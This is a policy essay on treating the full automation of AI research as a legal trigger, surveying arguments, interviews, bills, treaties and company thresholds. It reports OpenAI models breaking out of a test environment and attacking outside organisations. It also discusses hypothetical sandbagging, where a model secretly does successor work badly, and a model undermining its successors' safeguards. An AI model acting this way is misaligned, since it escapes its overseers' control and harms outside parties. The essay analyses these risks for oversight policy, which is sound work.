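For example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips might build a stronger AI to collect steel, and the new system might take apart the hardware the old one runs on. Giving the new system the same goal may not help. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the stronger one competes with the first for the same resources.

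The old system would therefore have reason to wait until it could align its successor, that is, make sure the successor pursued the old system's goals. Salib thinks an AI of roughly human ability could easily recognise the danger but would find alignment as hard as people do. He predicts progress would level off around that point, "at least if AIs have their way".

Salib acknowledges several ways this could fail. An AI might become able to improve itself before it could recognise the risk, or it might solve alignment early. AIs that would each prefer to wait might also improve themselves because they expected others to, although Salib argues that AIs could cooperate more easily than humans can.

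A stronger objection is that companies currently decide what to train, and they train their models to do the work they are given. Claude already writes code for later Claude models. To stop the process, a model would have to refuse the work or secretly do it badly, and the company could respond by training a more compliant one. Salib's argument also assumes that the AI has lasting goals that a successor could frustrate, and a developer might try to avoid giving it such goals. The argument may apply to an independent AI deciding its own future, but it is a poor reason to expect a pause at a company determined to continue.

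### How quickly institutions would change

Other critics doubt how much a rapid rise in capability would change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the speed of capability progress does. They reject the idea that superintelligence would remove these bottlenecks.

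This is mainly an objection to what people expect to happen after the fourth premise. A superintelligence could exist in a data centre while hospitals and courts continued much as before. But the same reasoning could apply inside AI companies, because managers have to trust an AI before they let it choose experiments, and staff need time to change how they work. In Burtsev's terms, slow adoption would reduce the share of each gain that the laboratory realises.

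AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict "speed limits". Slow adoption is least likely at AI companies, because they build the technology, know their own work better than any outside customer does, and gain a large advantage over competitors if they automate that work first. OpenAI's 100-fold shift of research compute in six months is an example of fast organisational change.

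Kapoor and colleagues have a stronger case outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up the development of new technology, because it would still have to wait for physical experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulatory approval.

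## The case for and against full automation as a legal trigger

Nobody can be sure that full automation would lead to an intelligence explosion, so a law that took effect at that point might restrict companies for little benefit. The case for such a law is that legislators cannot safely wait for certainty. Full automation would also matter without an explosion, because AI companies would no longer need people to direct the research.

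### Acting before the harm

Some campaigners want to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer with experience at multinational technology companies, argues that a rule defined by the final catastrophe takes effect only after the catastrophe has happened. This slightly overstates the problem, since a regulator could act on a forecast that a system was likely to cause extinction. But the developer would dispute the forecast, and the regulator would have no agreed test to settle the dispute.

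Many laws avoid this difficulty by applying earlier. Hernandez points out that European data protection rules let regulators fine a company for poor security before anyone has stolen its data. Arms control also relies on thresholds well short of a nuclear war, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Hernandez wants a ban on dangerous AI to name comparable precursors, such as the abilities to replicate, acquire resources and systematically deceive people.

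Full automation of AI research would be another precursor, but unlike plutonium, it has no unit of measurement. Hernandez warns that if AI safety specialists do not offer a usable definition, legislators will probably fall back on training compute because it is easy to measure, and companies will then design their systems to stay under the threshold.

A limit on automated research could also take effect before many dangerous abilities exist. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue that automation could bring risks much sooner. Claude Mythos was a large enough advance in cybersecurity to alarm governments, and Fist and Khan cannot rule out advances of that size every week or even every day. Defenders can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers have it, but they have no equally quick way to protect people from a new virus, and AI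 can already design working viral genomes. Officials would have to foresee each dangerous ability to write a separate rule for it, whereas a limit on automated research would slow them all.

The trigger would initially apply to very few companies. For their interviews, Field and colleagues counted five companies as frontier AI companies: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Inspectors could plausibly visit all five and the leading Chinese developers, but not every business that uses AI. This advantage may not last. Some of the researchers interviewed doubted that companies could keep a lead for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries.

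The last part of the case concerns human understanding. Anthropic accepts that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of AI systems. Fist and Khan add that a model with harmful tendencies that was put in charge of building its successors could undermine their safeguards. One frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues how staff might gradually stop understanding their models. They would first lose track of how a model works, and then the model would stop reasoning in text they can read. Finally, it would achieve things it could not explain to them even if it tried, just as a ten-year-old could not follow an explanation of today's language models. Any of this could happen before full automation, but afterwards a company might have nobody close enough to the work to notice, which would be dangerous even if research went no faster.

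### Who has asked for limits

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement about automated research. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

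The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it. OpenAI went a little further in its message of support, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company expected that acceleration might one day be "so high that the world will need to pace" AI progress. A law based on that condition would have an outcome trigger.

The leaders who signed a call on September 21 were less specific about the danger. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. The leaders called for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents.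 They also wanted countries to explore an international institution that could, among other things, convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not name the thresholds or mention automated research.

Some of them made firmer commitments in November. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the leaders of Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The framework is meant to cover risks including growing autonomy and loss of control.

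The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the 2025 statement on superintelligence, thought the September call was a good start but too weak. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Brakel, FLI's policy director, urged countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research had made it safe. Brakel attributed this demand to Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, who had called companies' self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter two weeks earlier (reported in Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

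Brakel's request is the most urgent of the three because it includes the word "immediately", but it is also the hardest to turn into a rule. People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, and a company could not tell from Brakel's wording whether it must stop using coding agents or could continue as long as it kept its staff. None of the three statements proposes full automation as a fixed line. The company employees come closest, because they want to be able to slow automated research.

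### What researchers said in interviews

The study by Field and colleagues is the most detailed evidence of what AI researchers think about such limits. They interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that automation would amplify all the other risks. One frontier-company researcher called it "kind of like a superset worry". In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would advance faster than institutions could adapt.

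The interviewers then asked about "red lines", which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Opinion was divided, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher described the most basic problem, which is that a red line must be concrete to be usable, but the more concrete it is, the less closely it tracks the danger of an intelligence explosion. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach it without being able to run a laboratory.

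Many of the sceptics preferred transparency. They suggested that companies report how far they had automated their research and give outsiders more insight into models used only internally. This matters because half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. The study's abstract gives a higher figure for internal use, 17 of 25. It also says that almost all participants favoured transparency, but the results mention only five who clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked.

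The study's arguments are more useful than its percentages, which are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 (14 per cent) who agreed, ten of whom they had found through personal contacts and referrals. They found others by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", whose authors had presumably thought about the danger more than most. Only one person worked out the themes from the transcripts, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews also took place before the companies' 2026 reports of how much research AI was doing, so some participants may since have changed their minds.

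### Whether the line is in the right place

Full automation might come too late to serve as a trigger. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People at OpenAI were still setting research priorities, so a law that applied only after full automation would not have covered the company. Research can also become many times faster before full automation, when such a law would not yet apply.

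One reply is that AI research will speed up dramatically only around full automation. A member of the AI Futures Project argued this in a comment on *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an early 2026 essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball. The commenter thought AI was then speeding up research by less than 50 per cent overall. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled makes this reply less reassuring, because people were still doing important parts of the work.

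Full automation need not be the only legal trigger. A law could require companies to report on automation much earlier and save its strictest limits for full automation, while other rules dealt with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Even a ban on reaching full automation would have to affect companies before they got there, because they would need to know when to stop. But regulators would then have to measure partial automation too.

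The opposite worry is that the trigger would apply too early, to research that turns out to be harmless. One frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI might automate research and it would be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have blocked progress for nothing. A former frontier-company researcher said that a line set too early could hold back beneficial work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it.

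A ban could also stop AI from helping to make AI safer. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic's models worked for several days on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. If a law prohibited all fully automated research, people would have to do this work more slowly. That would be especially awkward for Brakel, who wants the limits to last until research has made recursive self-improvement safe.

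Fist and Khan would therefore restrict only the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move staff and chips to other work. Companies could use them to repair flaws in widely used software, apply AI in fields such as medicine, or do safety research, such as finding better ways to control models. Under this plan, a limit on automated AI research would not have to slow innovation overall.

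Permitted research is hard to tell from restricted research. Making a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety, but it also makes the model a better research assistant, and the same agents and chips can be used for either kind of research. Fist and Khan leave open whether the restricted activities should be those above a certain speed or those aimed at particular abilities. Until someone answers that question, companies could use an exemption for safety research to do whatever they wanted by calling it safety research.

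Superintelligence might also arrive without full automation, in which case the trigger would miss it. A company could build it while people still chose the research questions, or by training a much larger model on many more chips. If people still did a substantial share of the work, they would limit its speed and be there to notice what was happening, so society would have more time and information. But if they did only 1 per cent, research could still become very fast. A country that wanted the outright prohibition on superintelligence that FLI called for in 2025 would need a second rule.

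### Whether anyone could enforce it

A company might avoid the trigger by keeping a few people on staff to approve what the AI had already decided. Hernandez expects this from experience of corporate law. Multinational companies comply with the wording of tax law while avoiding, by Hernandez's rough estimate, 80 per cent of what it was meant to achieve. Governments can tolerate that in taxation, but a ban on dangerous AI might fail if a single company got around it.

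A capability trigger would close this loophole, but the regulator would then have to establish what the AI could do, which is harder, and the company would hold most of the evidence. One frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that getting people to verify their compliance with red lines would be "a nightmare". Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. That fear is more reasonable for a worldwide ban on all self-improving software than for inspections of a few very large companies.

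Competition between countries may be a bigger obstacle. If the United States stopped its companies short of full automation and China did not, Chinese companies could take the lead just when a lead might start to grow by itself. *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledged that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, stopped on the same terms.

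The obvious answer is an agreement that each side can check. Brakel called for more investment in hardware verification, technology that could help countries monitor how others use their AI chips, to make a future deal between the United States and China possible. Fist and Khan also want the United States to extend its lead over other countries, so that it could slow down later without falling behind. One reader replied that this is hard to reconcile with a plan to move effort away from ever more capable models, because American companies would extend their lead by accelerating the research that the plan might restrict.

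It is also unclear how much China's companies want to win this particular race. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues in 2025 that the companies were "very application oriented" and mainly wanted to make money, and that people in China thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. If that were still true, a limit on full automation would do little harm to Chinese companies in the short term, but their government would also have less reason to negotiate one. The objection from rivalry applies to almost any national limit on AI, but it is more serious here because countries can count each other's chips more easily than they can check whether humans or AI systems are choosing the experiments in a foreign laboratory.

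In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball acknowledges that the United States has no safety standards for frontier models and no special testing requirements for AI that other AI has engineered. But he opposes imposing either for now, because he doubts that officials could design them well and thinks the rules would probably make safety worse. More advanced AI will also change which standards are possible and which are desirable.

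Ball would begin with independent verification. He compares today's AI companies to a Walmart that had to publish its accounts but had no auditors to check them. Within 24 hours of OpenAI releasing a model in February 2026, a campaign group accused the company of breaking California's SB 53, and no trusted body could settle the dispute. Ball proposes that private organisations, under federal oversight, check whether companies keep their own safety promises. These organisations would also report on what automated research means for the economy and national security. Insurers could require a company to pass such a check before covering its legal liability.

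Ball warns that the industry might capture the verifiers, the cost might keep out new companies, or the checks might become a formality. He also discloses that he advises two organisations in this field and holds a small stake in one of them, an AI insurance start-up. The idea has nonetheless gained support from the companies, and according to Brakel, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed by September that on-site inspectors test the safety of their systems.

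Ball is probably right that a detailed technical standard written now would soon be out of date. But verifiers who only check whether a company keeps its own promises cannot stop it from automating all its research if it never promised not to. Waiting could also lead to bad law. Fist and Khan expect that if automated research led to serious danger, the public would demand action and politicians might respond with badly designed or draconian rules. They cite a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also block computing power that other industries could use. Much of the preparation does not depend on where the line is drawn. Fist and Khan want the government to require more transparency about automated research and to hire people who understand it. Both steps would help officials draft a threshold later or decide that none was necessary.

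## Thresholds in bills, laws and proposed treaties

Legislators have started drafting bills without an agreed definition of superintelligence. By December 2026, members of Congress and of California's legislature had introduced or announced at least five measures against superintelligence or self-improving AI, none of which had become law. Britain also has a proposed Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Existing laws require frontier developers to assess and report risks, but none limits how much of its research a company may hand over to AI.

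| Text | Trigger | Who decides | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence, a "precursor" trait, or 10^25 operations | New federal department, and the courts | Permanent ban, or a pause for systems over the compute limit | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | More than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Compulsory testing | In committee since September 2025 |
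| MIRI draft treaty | More than 10^24 operations, or restricted research | Body set up by member states | Ban on both | Proposal only |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Self-improvement, or a model changing its own goals or controls | New federal agency | Ban until the agency approves | Announced in September 2026 |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Becker) | Compute spent on self-improvement, and the pace of progress | California's emergency services office | Caps and delays | Introduced in December 2026 |
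| McNerney's moratorium | Development of self-improving AI | Not yet reported | Temporary pause | Introduced in December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue for the heavier duties | State officials | Safety plans and reports | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to SB 53 | State officials | Safety plans and reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10^25 operations (presumption) | European Commission | Risk assessment and reports | In force |

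### Bills aimed at superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also ban systems with traits that might lead to superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department writes rules.

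The definition seems to have changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This wording would have banned human-level AI under the name of superintelligence. Because a "broad range" need not mean most tasks, it would probably also have covered the leading models of late 2026, which write software, prove theorems and find security flaws at least as well as most professionals.

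The bill as introduced appears to be narrower. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes a system that exceeds human ability and does not mention one that only matches it. Whether today's models qualify would then depend on which humans they must beat and how a court counts domains. A prosecutor could list many examinations and benchmarks on which a model beats humans, and the developer could respond with many research decisions, negotiations and everyday problems that it handles badly.

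A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody has shown that a 2026 model could do this, and nobody could safely run the full test. The early summary also included the ability to undermine the US government, which a capable propaganda tool might have.

The most important part of the bill for AI research is its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article by Del Schlangen, quotes the text, which defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Any one of them would make a system illegal. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*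 (2026) names three others: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

This is a capability trigger set well below full automation, because the drafters wrote "automate" without "fully" or "all". Claude was already leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research in August 2026, and METR has estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Schlangen accepts that whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. In their press release, the sponsors described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen is therefore probably right that the ban would cover frontier models already in use. It might even cover AlphaEvolve, which cut the training time of Google's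 Gemini models by only 1 per cent.

The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait, and it treats internal deployment the same as external deployment. That would close the gap left by laws that cover only products. But the ban on possession could also apply to anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) with a listed trait.

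Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, and recklessness in criminal law generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer cannot know before training exactly what a model will be able to do, but since METR published its estimate in November, a frontier developer could hardly claim that it had never considered that its next model might speed up research.

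The pause has a simpler trigger and covers any system trained with 10^25 operations or more. GPT-4 probably passed that level in 2023, so the leading models of 2026 are almost certainly above it. The pause would start at once and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

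The pause is hard to reconcile with the precursor ban, because the pause ends in licensing and the ban is permanent. If every leading model can automate some research, the ban would leave the department few frontier models to license, although Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and has spoken of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The capacity to automate research would be much harder to remove, because it is largely ordinary skill at programming and analysing data.

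Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports action on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. That bill would need a new definition of recursive self-improvement, because S. 5493 uses the phrase only once and does not define it.

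The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would make superintelligence a subject for government study. According to Legisletter, the bill covers AI trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over whatever it requested, including code, training data and weights. Those that refused, or deployed a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

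Under the bill's definition, a superintelligence must "match or exceed" people at most kinds of cognitive work. It must also be able to work unsupervised for long stretches in unstructured settings, and perhaps to alter itself to escape human control. The department would assess how close AI was to meeting this definition and develop options for the government "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". The text on Congress.wiki includes nationalisation among those options. Nothing becomes illegal when a system meets the definition.

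The largest models of late 2026 would have to enter the testing programme. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. The bill is weaker on internal use, because "deploy" means releasing a system, selling it or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A company that kept a model for its own researchers would still have to answer the department's requests, but the ban on deploying without compliance would not stop those researchers from using it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter records no later action. It too will lapse in January.

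The strictest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22. Owners would have to register any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s so that inspectors could check how they used it.

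Because better methods weaken any limit on operations, the draft treaty also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, such as work on more efficient training algorithms, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. These bans apply whether people or AI systems do the work, so inspectors would not need to find out how far a laboratory had automated its research, which is one of the hardest things for a regulator to establish. But they would have to judge which research was dangerous and monitor what scientists were working on, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

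Training a new model with 10^26 operations would take a hundred times the computation the treaty allows, so companies could not build successors to today's frontier models the way they do now. People could keep using existing AI that was safe. No government has adopted the draft, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Bills aimed at self-improvement

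Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, described the Human Control Over AI Act to CNBC in late September, before introducing it. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that, without human direction, alter their basic goals or the systems for containing them and shutting them down. Both bans would stay in place until the government had set up safeguards and an agency had approved the activity, so in practice self-improvement would need a licence.

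The new agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties. Knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness, the standard in the Sanders-Casar bill, so an employee who misjudged a model would be less likely to be prosecuted.

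Stan's account does not define recursive self-improvement. The ban would apply to coding agents in every frontier laboratory if AI only has to help build better AI, but to none of them yet if the process has to run without people. The wording on containment is more concrete. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 arguably changed their own containment, so a court could find that the ban covered them without deciding whether self-improvement had begun.

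California may act sooner than Congress. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) explains the term as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". The models of late 2026 do not meet that description, because people still set research priorities and judge results. Newsom also wants independent testing through training, development and deployment, and authority for the state to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, whether or not the model has improved itself.

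Two state senators introduced bills when the new legislative session opened on December 7. Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which has the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta, would regulate how companies use their compute. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes three main requirements:

- Leading developers would publish monthly reports on how much compute they devote to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures.
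- Companies could devote no more than a set share of their compute to recursive self-improvement, "in which AI systems build more capable successors".
- Companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train others.

California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

The waiting period could greatly slow improvement because it would lengthen each generation. A company whose models became three times better every three months would improve them more than 6,000-fold in two years. If the law added a three-month wait to each generation, the company would complete four generations in that time instead of eight, and the improvement would be 81-fold. The company could recover part of the difference by using the wait for work that did not need the new model.

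The cap would restrain companies less, because it limits a share of their compute rather than an amount. A company that doubled its chips could double the compute it spent on self-improvement and stay within the cap, unless the state lowered the cap at its next review. The state would also have to decide which compute counts as self-improvement. If an AI agent designs an experiment that occupies 10,000 chips for a week, running the agent may take a tiny fraction of the compute that the experiment takes. The cap would be easy to meet if the state counted only the agent's compute, but it could cover most of a laboratory's research if the state counted every experiment that an agent helped design.

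Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later, describes a more conditional measure. If AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems, the emergency services office could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, delay internal deployment, and make companies devote a percentage of their compute to reducing risk. The limits would depend on an outcome, and according to the article, companies would face none until lawmakers had made the required findings. If so, the state might respond slowly, because a legislature takes longer to act than an emergency office.

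Becker's bill would probably apply to frontier developers as soon as it took effect. Becker said it would cover the five laboratories moving fastest, though he didn't name them, and the leading laboratories already use AI to build its successors. If the limits require a finding of danger, METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic and the July break-out at OpenAI would both support that finding. The state would not have to show that research was fully automated, because it could tighten or relax the limits gradually.

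KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills from two state senators. One of them, Jerry McNerney, proposed a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. Another of his bills would require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. The package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

A moratorium needs a more exact definition than a cap does. If a company misclassifies some work under a cap, its figures are off by a few points, but under a moratorium it may have broken the law. The two Focal News articles define the target of McNerney's pause differently. One describes it as AI systems that build more capable successors, in which case the pause could stop much of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI. The other describes it as AI that can improve itself "without human intervention",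 in which case the pause might stop nothing at present.

Timing may be as serious a problem. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. But a California statute passed in 2027 normally takes effect on January 1, 2028, unless two-thirds of each house vote to bring it into force immediately. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028, and several AI Futures Project forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

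### What the existing laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and today's largest models exceed its threshold of 10^26 operations. The law centers on "catastrophic risk", which a California Assembly analysis of the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

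The definition covers internal use, since it includes "development" and "use". But it applies only to incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Automating AI research is not one of them. A large developer could hand all its research to AI, and would have to discuss the change in its risk summaries to the state only so far as it affected the risk of such an incident.

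The company would write those summaries itself, so employees may be a better source of information. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at leading laboratories, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it, and that the provisions removed included ones on safety and liability.

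Reporting after an incident can also be slow. SB 53's usual 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done in July. A company that took as long to notice a reportable incident could comply with the law without telling the state for four weeks. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had lost control of its models and failed to disclose the episode promptly. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or they had reached outside networks.

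California Governor Gavin Newsom had also signed bills on independent audits by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Auditors could check a company's claims about its internal use of AI, but they would still need a legal standard for how much automation is too much.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to SB 53, with the same compute threshold and a similar revenue test. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, much shorter than California's usual deadline. The law sets no limit on automated research, so a company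 that complied with SB 53 would not have to change how it built its models.

The European Union comes closest to regulating automated research as a risk in its own right. All the leading models exceed the 10^25 operations at which its AI Act presumes systemic risk, so their developers must assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. The code lists automating AI research and development, and self-improvement, among the capabilities that developers should consider as sources of systemic risk. It lets companies define most of their own risk levels and does not require them to stop when a model reaches a particular degree of automation.

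This Act, too, is weakest in its coverage of internal use. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, or to models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A company could argue that these exemptions cover a model that only helps its staff develop the next one. Regulators could cite a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) indicating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Courts have not settled the matter. The exemption for work before release ends once the company starts selling the model, but by then the model may already have helped build its successor.

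### Voluntary commitments and Anthropic's draft bill

The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. Companies signed one set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House plans minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments apply to companies that have signed, regardless of what their models can do, so a developer that automated all its research would take on no new duties.

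Despite its name, the accord is not about superintelligence in the sense that Sanders or MIRI uses the word. On the same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", having complained that "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A statute with its own definition would therefore keep its meaning. A bill that used "superintelligence" without defining it would be more open to dispute, because a company could point out that the government applies the word to ordinary chatbots.

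Anthropic has been seeking a federal law with a much narrower trigger. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to connect full automation of research to a particular disaster and show that the disaster was close, using evidence that mostly belongs to the company. The automation alone would not be enough, nor would an estimate that progress had doubled in speed.

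The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. A broad version, if Congress passed it, could cancel SB 53 and the RAISE Act and prevent California from enforcing limits like Becker's.

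## Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Unlike California's and New York's laws, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all list automated AI research as a danger in its own right. The companies use two kinds of test. A replacement test depends on whether AI could do the work of research staff, and a speed test depends on how much AI progress has sped up.

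| Threshold | Replacement test | Speed test | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | Goals for security and monitoring; outside review of heavily redacted risk reports |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | AI is worth a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | None | Safeguards before release, and tighter security |
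| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | An AI research scientist better than any human one | A new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | None | Progress "substantially" faster than in the past | Protection of model weights |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | None | Stronger protection of model weights |

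### Anthropic: from a junior researcher to a doubling of progress

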